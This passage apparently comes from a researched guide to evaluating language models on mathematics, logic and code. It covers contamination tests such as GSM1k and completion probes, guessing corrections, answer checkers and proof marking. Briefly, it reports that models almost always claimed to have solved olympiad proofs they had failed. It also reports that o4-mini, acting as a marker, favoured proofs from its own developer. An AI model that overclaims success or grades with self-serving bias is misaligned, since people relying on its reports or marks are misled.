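| Private set | FrontierMath, most of it | the questions stay off the web | model providers receive them during tests |
| Items generated for each test | arithmetic or puzzles written by a program | the exact item did not exist before | heavy practice on the same type of item |

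Generated items offer this protection only if they are new for each test. ZebraLogic's puzzles were also generated by a program, but they were published as a fixed set that anyone could copy. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) generate new problems every time they test a model. They estimate that each of their 44 tasks has more than 10^15 possible problems. If a training collection contained 10^12 of these, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of including a particular new problem. But the problems are less varied than these numbers suggest. For example, many versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, differ only in the peg labels or the starting position.

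Date windows depend on knowing when a model's training data ends. The model's release date is a safer boundary than the date the developer gives for the main training phase, because later phases may use newer text. A new contest problem can still closely resemble an old one, so a model may copy a similar solution from its training data even if it never saw the problem itself.

Private questions are no longer entirely private once someone uses them to test a commercial model, because they have to pass through the provider's computers. Zhang and colleagues accepted this risk with their own private test because they assumed that providers typically don't train on such data. They also held back a few finished problems in case of a leak. Even a test that stays secret can saturate, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

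### Writing a new version of GSM8K

Zhang and colleagues built a new test with the same kind of problems as GSM8K to find out how much of a model's GSM8K score comes from having seen the questions in training. They paid people in the United States to write the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K examples and wrote a problem with a given number of steps. Other people then solved the problems without seeing the answers, and the team dropped any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every check. The team kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, and named the test GSM1k. The work cost about $180,000.

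A lower score on GSM1k suggests that a model saw GSM8K questions in training only if the two tests are equally hard. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Separately, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes and averaged 4.36 on GSM1k and 4.07 on GSM8K. The team also tested two early models that could not have trained on GSM8K and found little difference between their scores on the two tests. This is weak evidence because such models solve almost nothing; the largest version of GPT-2 scored below 1% on both.

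| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7% | 80.6% | −1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

For a model that scores around 80%, a gap of up to about three points could be chance, so the first three models in the table clearly did worse on the new problems, and the last three did about equally well on both tests. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern across more models, with little or no drop among the strongest of the time. The developers of those strongest models may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. The team favours the second explanation because Mistral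 Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and Mistral seems unlikely to have filtered the data for just one model.

A drop does not prove that the test questions leaked. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test items, since models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities generally had larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it did not assign the text an especially high probability. The researchers suspect that its training on synthetic data passed on the reasoning behind GSM8K answers without the questions themselves. The Llemma models had almost no drop, although their training data contained a few GSM8K items and they assigned the text a high probability.

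The size of the drop from GSM8K to GSM1k also depends on the prompt. With a different set of solved examples, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 3.1 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K with the first prompt, but 6.4 points lower with the second. Its GSM8K score was only 18.7% with the first prompt, compared with 76.0% with the second, so the first result reflects the prompt more than exposure to test questions.

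### Asking a model to finish the question

Wu and colleagues tested for memorised questions by giving models only the beginning of a problem. One MATH-500 problem starts "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question about divisors.

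The researchers repeated this across six benchmarks. The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a question, reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (school contest) | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
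| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. In the same test on LiveMathBench, which was released after both models, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. Qwen's much higher score on MATH-500 is hard to explain unless it had seen the questions in training, because mathematical skill does not reveal the missing part of a question.

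The test works less well when the model is given more of the question. Llama exactly completed 10% of the AIME 2025 questions when given 80% of the text, although the contest took place after the model's release. Contest questions often end in stock phrases, which a model can predict.

A high completion rate proves that a model saw the questions in training, but its score may not be inflated by the same amount, because it might have solved many of them anyway. A model can also have a low completion rate on a contaminated test, because it can learn a solution from a reworded copy without memorising the original text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that methods for detecting contamination can miss it in reasoning models.

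Exposure can also mislead researchers who use a benchmark to study training methods. Several studies in 2025 reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on mathematics tests even when reinforcement learning rewarded them at random. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but not with a Llama model. They then generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen on those with five or ten calculation steps. Qwen improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. They conclude that random rewards had merely helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

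This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed more than whether the model had seen the problems. The new problems were long calculations with decimal answers, very different from competition mathematics, and the reward for correct answers also gave partial credit for close ones. The safer conclusion is that a training method that works only for Qwen on MATH-500 needs testing on other models and newer problems.

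### Comparing problems from before and after a model's release

Contests that publish new problems every year allow a comparison by date. In the completion test above, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the endings of six AIME 2024 questions but no AIME 2025 questions. Scores can also be compared across years, and some small models that scored well on older contests did poorly on AIME 2025.

MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics contests soon after the problems appear, found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024. Because one year's contest can be harder than another's, the researchers compared the models with human contestants. If a model would have ranked much higher among the contestants in 2024 than in 2025, a harder 2025 contest is unlikely to be the reason, because it would have lowered the contestants' scores too. But each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a single problem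 changes a score by 3.3 percentage points.

LiveCodeBench dates its problems, which allows finer comparisons. It plots scores by month and shows that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems that the practice site LeetCode published from September 2023 onwards, around the time the models' training data ended. Scores on problems from other sites changed much less, which suggests that the models had mainly been exposed to LeetCode problems. An evaluator who wants to rank models would therefore test them all on problems from the same period, starting after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. This leaves fewer problems to test on, especially when one of the models is very new.

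### Changing the numbers or the clues

Researchers can also alter existing questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, published in 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A template for the duck problem could change Janet's name and the 16 eggs but keep the steps the same. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and their scores varied from one set of versions to the next.

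Hong, Wu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, did the same with harder problems. They took 115 problems from MATH and generated five versions of each. All 33 models in their results did worse on the new versions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct dropped from 87.8% to 72.7%, GPT-4o from 83.5% to 76.7%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 100% to 92.5%.

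Part of the drop probably comes from harder questions. One of the original problems concerns a right triangle with shorter sides of 10 and 24, so the longest side is 26. In a new version, the shorter sides are 16 and 10, and the longest side is the square root of 356, which is not a whole number. Hong and colleagues controlled the difficulty by hand and found no significant increase in calculation errors. But even Llama 3.1 8B's base version, which solved only 39.1% of the originals, lost 14.6 points, almost as much as Qwen's 15.1. Memorization alone seems unlikely to explain both losses. A large drop is better evidence of exposure when similarly capable models lose much less on the same questions.

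Logic puzzles are easier to alter without making them harder. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, everyone either always tells the truth or always lies. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a liar, and Ben says that they are both liars. Ben can't be telling the truth, because he would then be a liar, so he is lying and Ann is truthful. If Ben says instead that exactly one of them is a liar, then Ben is truthful and Ann is lying. A model that has memorised the first puzzle may well give the first answer to the second puzzle.

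Xie and colleagues used this method in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, also from 2024. Their memorisation score multiplies a model's accuracy on the original puzzles by the share of its solved puzzles that it gets wrong when they are slightly altered. A model that solves 90% of the originals and fails on the altered versions of a third of those would score 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.30. Models they fine-tuned on the puzzles often solved nearly all of them but failed on many altered ones. The same training also made the models better at puzzles they had never seen.

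### How unequal exposure reverses a ranking

Suppose model A solves 70% of the problems that are new to it and 95% of those it has seen in training. Model B solves 75% of new problems and has seen none of the test. If 30% of the test items were in A's training data, A's score is

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 95% = 77.5%.

A therefore scores 2.5 points higher than B, although B scores five points higher on new problems. A leads if it has seen more than 20% of the items. If both models had seen the same share of the items and gained equally from it, both scores would be too high, but B would still lead.

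In Zhang and colleagues' results, Math-Shepherd, a small model specialised in mathematics, beat Llama 3 70B on GSM8K by 82.6% to 81.7% but lost on the new problems in GSM1k by 75.4% to 80.6%. Its lead on GSM8K was small enough to be chance, but the gap on GSM1k was too large for that, and Llama also led on GSM1k with the second prompt. Similarly, in Hong and colleagues' experiment, the specialised model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct led GPT-4o by 4.3 points on the original MATH problems, which is five problems out of 115, but trailed by 4.0 points on the altered ones.

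Models can also change rank between tests for reasons other than contamination. Soofi S scores higher than Nemotron 3 Nano on HumanEval (73.8% vs. 72.2%) but lower on LBPP (31.0% vs. 38.1%), a programming test designed with contamination in mind. LBPP is much harder, so the reversal could reflect a difference in ability on hard problems rather than exposure to HumanEval.

### Practice on the same kind of task

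Training on problems that resemble a test is legitimate, and GSM8K comes with training problems for that purpose. Srivastava and colleagues count learning general methods from such problems as genuine learning and regard only the memorisation of exact items as contamination. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a reworded test question can look exactly like a practice question.

Training a model on problems similar to those in a test is legitimate, but it can make comparisons unfair. Suppose an older model scores 40% and a newer one 60%, and only the newer model was trained on many similar problems. The newer model could be better at reasoning, or the extra training on similar problems could explain the gap. New test questions won't show which explanation is right, because that training helps with them too.

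*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposes fine-tuning every model on the same set of task-related examples before comparing scores. If the older model in the example then rose to 65% and the newer one to 66%, most of the original gap would have come from differences in task-related training. In the paper's experiments on MMLU and GSM8K, newer models clearly outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of computing, but this lead largely disappeared after the fine-tuning.

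The method works only if evaluators have enough suitable practice material and can fine-tune every model, which many commercial providers don't allow. Equal practice also doesn't erase answers that one model has memorised, so the test itself should still be new. Researchers who want to know whether one training method produces better models than another should compare scores after equal practice, but a buyer who will use the model as it comes needs its score without the extra training, preferably on problems from the buyer's own work.

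## How mathematical and logical answers are collected and marked

A score depends on the form of the answer, even on problems that no model has seen before. The format determines the expected score from guessing, whether a partly correct answer gets any credit, and how likely marking errors are.

### Multiple choice and the guessing correction

Multiple-choice items are the easiest to mark, because the answer is one of a few letters and there is no partial credit. The same model can still get different scores depending on whether its answer is extracted from a written response or chosen by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the options. Comparing probabilities gives every item an answer, so random guessing scores about 25% on items with four options. A written response may contain no letter, or two, and then usually counts as wrong. A model that guesses at random and leaves out the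 letter on a fifth of the items would score about 20%.

An evaluator who uses probabilities also has to choose whether to compare the letters A to D or the full text of each option. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which puts long options at a disadvantage. Suppose one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has five tokens with a probability of 0.7 each. The short option scores higher, with 0.25 against 0.17. If the harness averages over the tokens to remove the effect of length, the long option scores higher, with 0.7 against 0.5.

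A guessing correction estimates how many answers a model knew. If it knows a share *p* of the answers and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest, its expected score is *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*s* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

After correction for guessing, a score of 60% on four-option questions becomes 0.35/0.75, or 46.7%. Such a model would answer 46.7% of the questions correctly without guessing and gain another 13.3 points by guessing on the rest. The same score becomes 55.6% with ten options and 20% with two.

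The correction for guessing doesn't change the order of two models on a single test, but it widens the gap between them, especially when questions have fewer options. It can therefore change their order in an average over several tests. Suppose model A leads model B by six points on a ten-option test, and B leads A by five points on a two-option test. A has the higher uncorrected average. After the correction, A's lead on the first test is 6.7 points and B's lead on the second is 10, so B has the higher average.

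Readers can easily mistake a corrected score for an uncorrected one. Hugging Face's public ranking of open models gave Llama-2-7B 9.57 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. A user who calculated 18.61 asked about the discrepancy in a forum thread called *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*. The correction for guessing accounts for the whole difference, since (18.61 − 10)/90 is 9.57%.

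The formula assumes that a model either solves a question or guesses at random among all the options. If it can rule out two of the four options whenever it can't solve a question, and guesses between the other two, a score of 60% means that it solves only 20% of the questions.

### What the options give away

Wrong options often differ so much from the right one that a model can pick the answer without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose from the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. MMLU-Pro's makers had used GPT-4 Turbo to write the additional wrong options, which made random guessing less likely to succeed but apparently made the right answer easier to spot. The guessing correction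 only lowers the MMLU-Pro score from 41% to 34%, so it doesn't remove this effect.

These figures show how well a model can answer from the options alone after being trained to do so. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the options. A model that also sees the question may not use clues in the options at all.

Chandak and colleagues propose leaving out the answer options. In their method, called answer matching, the model writes a free answer and a second model compares it with the reference answer. They tried this and other methods on the hardest MATH problems, using responses from Qwen2.5-7B. A rule-based checker can mark free answers to these problems reliably, so they used its marks as the standard. The table gives each method's agreement with those marks as Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

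| How the evaluator decides whether an item is correct | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| The right option's text has the highest probability | 0.07 |
| The model picks the right option from the full list | 0.26 |
| The model judges each option separately and gets all of them right | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the free answer without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 compares the free answer with the reference | 0.97 |
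| DeepSeek-V3 compares the free answer with the reference | 0.98 |

The low figures for the option-based methods can occur even when every letter is read correctly, because these methods set the model a different task and its result on an item can change between attempts. Still, 85% of the disagreements for ordinary multiple choice were items that the model got right with options and wrong without them. Judging each option separately gave an overall score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. The two methods often disagreed about individual items, though, so a plausible overall score is weak evidence that the marking is right.

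Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that have a single correct answer and make sense without the options, 126 from GPQA-Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro. Because many of the answers are in words, people marked 800 responses from four models by hand. Recent models used to match responses to the reference answers agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other. Without the options, accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond questions dropped by over 20%, and the best model reached about 60%. Model rankings also changed. Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond and Gemma 3 27B fell on MMLU-Pro, while several of OpenAI's smaller models rose.

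Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote shorter responses without options. When options are present, a model typically solves the problem first, and if its result is not on the list, it tries again or checks the options one by one. The model can therefore use the list to detect some of its mistakes. The study did not test whether a model could get credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once, which is the main open question about answer matching.

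### Options, labels and grids in logic

Logic benchmarks differ even more in how likely a guess is to be right. LogiQA questions have four options, and in FOLIO the model judges whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. ZebraLogic requires a complete grid, and its headline score counts a puzzle as solved only if every cell is right. A puzzle with five houses and five features, such as the owner's name, pet and drink, has 120 ways to assign each feature and 120^5, or about 25 billion, possible grids.

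| Benchmark | Required answer | Blind guessing earns | A score of 60% after the guessing correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | one of three labels | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| LogiQA | one of four options | 25% | 46.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, ordering seven objects | one of seven options | 14.3% | 53.3% |
| ZebraLogic, large puzzles | a complete grid | practically 0% | 60.0% |

The corrected percentages still measure different things. On LogiQA, a model can find the answer by ruling out three wrong conclusions, without working out why the fourth follows. On FOLIO, a model that fails to find a proof can answer "unknown" and be marked correct without showing that the conclusion is undetermined. If a third of the items are unknown, a model that correctly labels only 40% of the others as true or false and answers "unknown" everywhere else scores 60%. An evaluator can detect this by reporting accuracy for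 each label.

A whole-grid score, by contrast, gives no credit for a partly correct grid. If a model filled in each of 25 cells correctly with 95% probability and its errors were independent, it would score 95% by cell but only 28% by grid. In these puzzles, each value appears exactly once in its row, so a misplaced pet means that at least two cells are wrong. Errors therefore cluster in fewer grids than they would if they were independent, but the gap between the two scores can still be large. A model that scores 60% on ZebraLogic may well have filled in more than 60% of the cells correctly, whereas a model can score 60% on FOLIO without having proved that many of its answers.

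### Whole numbers and mathematical expressions

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and guessing on all 30 problems would give 0.03 correct answers on average. Informed guessing is a bigger concern, because a model can work out a few small cases, spot a pattern and give the number it predicts without showing that the pattern holds. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found in *Proof or Bluff?* that models often reason this way. A test that marks only the final answer gives full marks when the pattern happens to be right.

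AIME's format also avoids most arguments over notation. If the solution to a problem is 7/9, the contest asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, 16. But a model that finds 7/9 and then adds wrongly gets no credit.

MATH, by contrast, accepts fractions, roots, intervals and other expressions. Suppose the reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}`, which is how LaTeX, a typesetting language, writes one half, and three models answer 1/2, 0.5 and `\frac{1}{2}`. A program that compares the characters accepts only the third. A better checker goes through three steps:

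1. It finds the final answer in the response, for example inside a box or after the words "the answer is", and removes dollar signs and units.
2. It converts the answer and the reference into mathematical objects, often with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. One half is now a number, however the model wrote it.
3. It subtracts one from the other and checks whether the result is zero.

All three answers now pass. But 0.333333 is marked wrong when the reference answer is 1/3, because the two differ by about 0.0000003. The checker needs a tolerance for rounding, and the evaluator has to decide how large to make it and whether to accept a rounded answer when the question asks for an exact one.

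A checker that tests only whether two expressions are equal can also accept wrong answers. If the task is to factor x² − 1, the right answer is (x − 1)(x + 1), but the checker will also accept a model's answer that repeats x² − 1, because the two expressions are equal.

MathArena adds two safeguards, as *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) explains. If its checker can't parse an answer, MathArena prompts the model to restate it in the right format. A language model also marks every answer, and a person reviews the fewer than 1% of cases where its mark differs from the checker's. FrontierMath doesn't need to extract answers because the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer as a number or a SymPy object, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Each answer scores one point if correct and zero if wrong or missing.

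Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Gap… or Not?* that translation errors and details of the evaluation skew comparisons of mathematics scores across languages. For instance, a checker built for English may read the German answer 0,5, which means one half, as two numbers.

### Re-marking 3,751 models

In February 2025, Hugging Face showed how much an answer checker can affect a public ranking. Its Open LLM Leaderboard included the 1,324 hardest MATH test problems and required models to end with the words "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The software looked for those words, converted the answer with SymPy and compared it with the reference answer.

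Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures at every step of marking answers. A model that ended with "So it's `\frac{1}{9}`" got no credit because it had not used the required sentence. The leaderboard's software read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as the number 0, and could not read intervals, matrices or "100%". It also rejected "k = 1" when the reference answer was 1.

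Hugging Face replaced the old checker with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, or 4.66 points. The gains were very uneven, so the ranking changed. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because they usually boxed their answers, a format the old checker could not read. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. On the algebra and prealgebra problems, some models gained nearly 90 points.

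The top 20 in mathematics changed substantially, and Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead. In the overall ranking, which also includes other kinds of test, the top four models stayed in place, but many others rose by 200 places or more.

The old checker especially penalized models trained to follow instructions. In the leaderboard forum thread *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes asked about a large gap in mathematics scores between this model and its base version. The leaderboard's team replied that such models did not follow the format of the solved examples in the prompt. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, tends to copy the pattern of the examples, including the final sentence. The old ranking therefore partly measured how closely a model imitated the examples. This matters to a developer whose software has to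 read the output, but failure to imitate the examples is weak evidence that a model is bad at mathematics.

### When the format makes the problem harder

If the required format makes a model reason worse, a better checker can't fix that. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested for this effect using JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Four models solved the same 100 hard MATH problems, once in free text and once in JSON with separate fields for known values, approach, steps and final answer.

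| Model | Free text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 44.0% |

Sonnet and Haiku score about the same in free text but differ by 36 points in JSON. GPT-4o-mini scores higher than GPT-4o in free text but lower in JSON. Extraction errors do not explain the lower scores in JSON, because the software could read every response that was successfully generated. Longer instructions explain only a small part of the drop, since Haiku still scored 80.7% when Fan asked for the same information in ordinary prose.

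Much of Haiku's loss came from responses cut off by the token limit, but GPT-4o-mini's loss remained even when Fan quadrupled the limit. When the models could reason freely before filling in the JSON, Haiku and GPT-4o-mini recovered at least 80% of what they had lost, give or take a point. On GSM8K, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points, so testing the format only on easy problems would have missed the effect.

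### Marking proofs

A written proof leaves little room for guessing and allows partial credit, but an expert has to mark it. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six proof problems worth seven points each. Petrov and colleagues gave the 2025 problems to 11 reasoning models, with four attempts per problem. The four markers had competed on their national olympiad teams or reached the final stage of selection for them. Two of them independently marked each solution, using a scheme that gave points for substantial progress.

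DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version scored highest, with 12.6 of 42 points (30%). Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3, o3 got 9.1 and o4-mini got 8.0. The other seven models got 2.0 or less. o4-mini's score was 19% of the available points, while OpenAI had reported 99.5% for it on the 2025 AIME with a Python interpreter.

USAMO problems are much harder than AIME problems, so the format doesn't explain the whole gap. A cleaner comparison comes from one of the six USAMO problems, which asks for all whole numbers k that make a certain expression an integer, with a proof. The model QwQ correctly found that the answer is all even numbers, which could have earned full marks on a final-answer test. It then boxed only the number 2, apparently because it had been trained to box a single answer. The human markers gave QwQ an average of 0.0 out of 7 for that problem, and no model averaged more than 0.3.

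The most common faults were logical errors and unjustified steps. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

Petrov and colleagues also had three language models mark the same proofs, giving each one the marking scheme and a correct solution. The table shows the average totals out of 42 for five of the 11 models.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human markers | Claude 3.7 as marker | o3-mini as marker | o4-mini as marker |
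|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

None of the three model markers ranked the same model first as the human markers did. Claude 3.7 and o4-mini both ranked o4-mini first, while o3-mini ranked QwQ first. The marks from o4-mini were closest to the human marks, but it favoured models from its own developer, giving OpenAI's proofs 41.3% more points. A reference solution evidently helped these markers much less than a reference answer helps with short responses, because marking a proof requires following an unfamiliar argument and finding the step that fails.

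Both the proofs and the automatic marking improved greatly within a year. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, GPT-5.4 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. MathArena's team had a panel of three models mark every proof. If their marks were within a point, the lowest counted, because model markers tend to be generous. Otherwise, each model saw the others' reasons and marked again. A bug made this margin two points instead of one. For the three models that also served as markers, the panel's totals were within 0.6 percentage points of the final human-reviewed scores.

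Single models were less reliable markers than the panel. Gemini gave its own proofs 85.7%, against a reviewed score of 74.4%, and gave Claude's 66.1%, against 47.0%. GPT-5.4's marks were close to the reviewed scores for all three models. The panel's agreement with the human reviewers is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, because the reviewers could read its explanations. On the two geometry problems, which produced pages of algebra, the reviewers also assumed that the panel had found every flaw.

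Official contest marking is a more independent check. The organisers of the 2025 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, marked AI solutions by the same rules as human ones, though the markers knew which solutions came from AI. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, running in software that let it check and revise its proofs, scored 86%, enough to place it among the top three human contestants. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that contests with 6 to 12 problems can show progress but can't reliably rank models.

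A model that scores well on proofs may still fail to notice when no proof exists. For the BrokenArXiv test, MathArena's team altered results from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. Marking is easy because any claimed proof must be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.5%, GPT-5.4 scored 37.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.7%.

Another way to avoid human marking is to require proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. This check settles whether a proof is valid, but it gives no partial credit, so a mostly correct proof can fail because of a small error. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 proved 17.1% of 41 statements from recent research papers in Lean. Those statements were much harder than olympiad problems, so the difference between this score and its USAMO score can't be attributed to the format alone.

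### Wrong reference answers

All these methods can fail if the reference answer is wrong or the question makes no sense. Even Lean, which needs no reference answer, checks a proof only against the formal statement of the problem, which can be wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) cleaned parts of 15 older benchmarks and called the results platinum benchmarks. GSM8K-Platinum is the cleaned version of GSM8K. The researchers gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. One GSM8K problem contradicts itself by giving a farmer ten stalls at the start and twenty a sentence later.

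Reviewers removed 26 problems from a random sample of 300 in GSM8K and corrected the reference answer to one more. These 27 problems make up 9% of the sample, far more than the 2% that GSM8K's makers had given as an upper limit for serious errors. The true share could be higher, because the reviewers' method misses any faulty problem on which all the models agree with the reference answer.

The models averaged 10.1 errors before the cleaning and 5.2 afterwards, so about half of their apparent mistakes came from faults in the test. On the 274 remaining problems, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini made one error each, o1 and Llama 3.1 405B made two each, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o made seven.

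Faulty items can hide differences of this size. Suppose model A makes two real errors and disagrees with the reference answer on eight faulty items, while model B makes seven real errors and disagrees on three. Both have ten errors on the original test, but on the cleaned test A has two and B has seven. If B disagreed on only two faulty items, it would lead on the original test and fall behind on the cleaned one. Cleaning does not reliably rank the very best models, because the difference between one error and two is a single problem.

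The share of faulty items varies widely between benchmarks. Vendrow and colleagues removed only 2 of 270 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, and none of 200 program-generated logical deduction puzzles from BIG-Bench. Benchmarks written by experts can also contain many errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark. An earlier Epoch AI change log, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, lists a public problem that was worded incorrectly, and several models had correctly answered the question as written. Scores from the first and second versions of FrontierMath are results on different tests, even for the same model.

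## How programs are marked by running them

Code benchmarks mark a program by running tests that compare its outputs with the expected ones. Evaluators usually hide most of the tests from the model, because a model given the expected outputs could write a program that just prints them.

A program normally has to pass every test to get credit, so one that passes 19 of 20 scores zero, the same as one that crashes immediately. This makes sense for software, since a payment system that works 95% of the time is broken, but it also means that a single faulty test can give a correct program a score of zero.

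The harness also stops any program that runs too long. Suppose the task is to count the equal pairs in a list of 200,000 numbers. A program that compares every pair makes about 20 billion comparisons, which takes 200 seconds at 100 million per second. A program that sorts the list first needs a few million steps and finishes in a fraction of a second. Under a two-second limit, only the sorting program passes, although both programs are correct. If the longest list in the tests had 100 numbers, both would pass.

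Tests check a program only on the inputs they contain. A program that fails on 5% of possible inputs has a 66% chance of passing eight tests picked at random.

### More tests for the same functions

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used a tool they named EvalPlus to add tests to HumanEval's 164 problems, which originally had about eight tests each. They asked ChatGPT for difficult inputs, altered those automatically to get thousands more, and ran a checked reference solution to find the expected outputs. The new version, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per problem on average. They also found 18 defects in HumanEval's own reference solutions.

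In one HumanEval problem, the function must return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the shared elements, then turned them into a Python set, which doesn't preserve order, and back into a list. It still passed HumanEval's tests because the numbers 2 and 3 happen to come out in order. When the shared elements are 1, 6 and 8, the program returns 8, 1, 6, so it fails HumanEval+.

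| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Programs that only the new tests reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 |

Phind-CodeLlama went from three problems behind ChatGPT to six ahead. Both columns give results for the same programs, so random variation between runs can't explain the change. Six problems out of 164 is still a small lead, and the order might reverse again on another set of functions.

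### Contest problems and ratings

HumanEval's functions are short, and an obvious method usually works. Contest problems like those in LiveCodeBench need an algorithm that is fast enough for large inputs, so the time limit matters much more. LiveCodeBench reports the share of problems solved among those released within a window of dates.

Some developers give a rating on Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests, instead of a percentage. The site rates people by whom they beat. If contestants *i* and *j* have ratings *Rᵢ* and *Rⱼ*, the chance that *i* finishes ahead of *j* is

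*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Rⱼ* − *Rᵢ*)/400)).

The formula gives a contestant a 50% chance of finishing ahead of someone with the same rating, and a 91% chance against someone rated 400 points lower. To rate a model, an evaluator runs it on the problems of a past contest, works out where it would have finished, and finds the rating at which the formula predicts that place.

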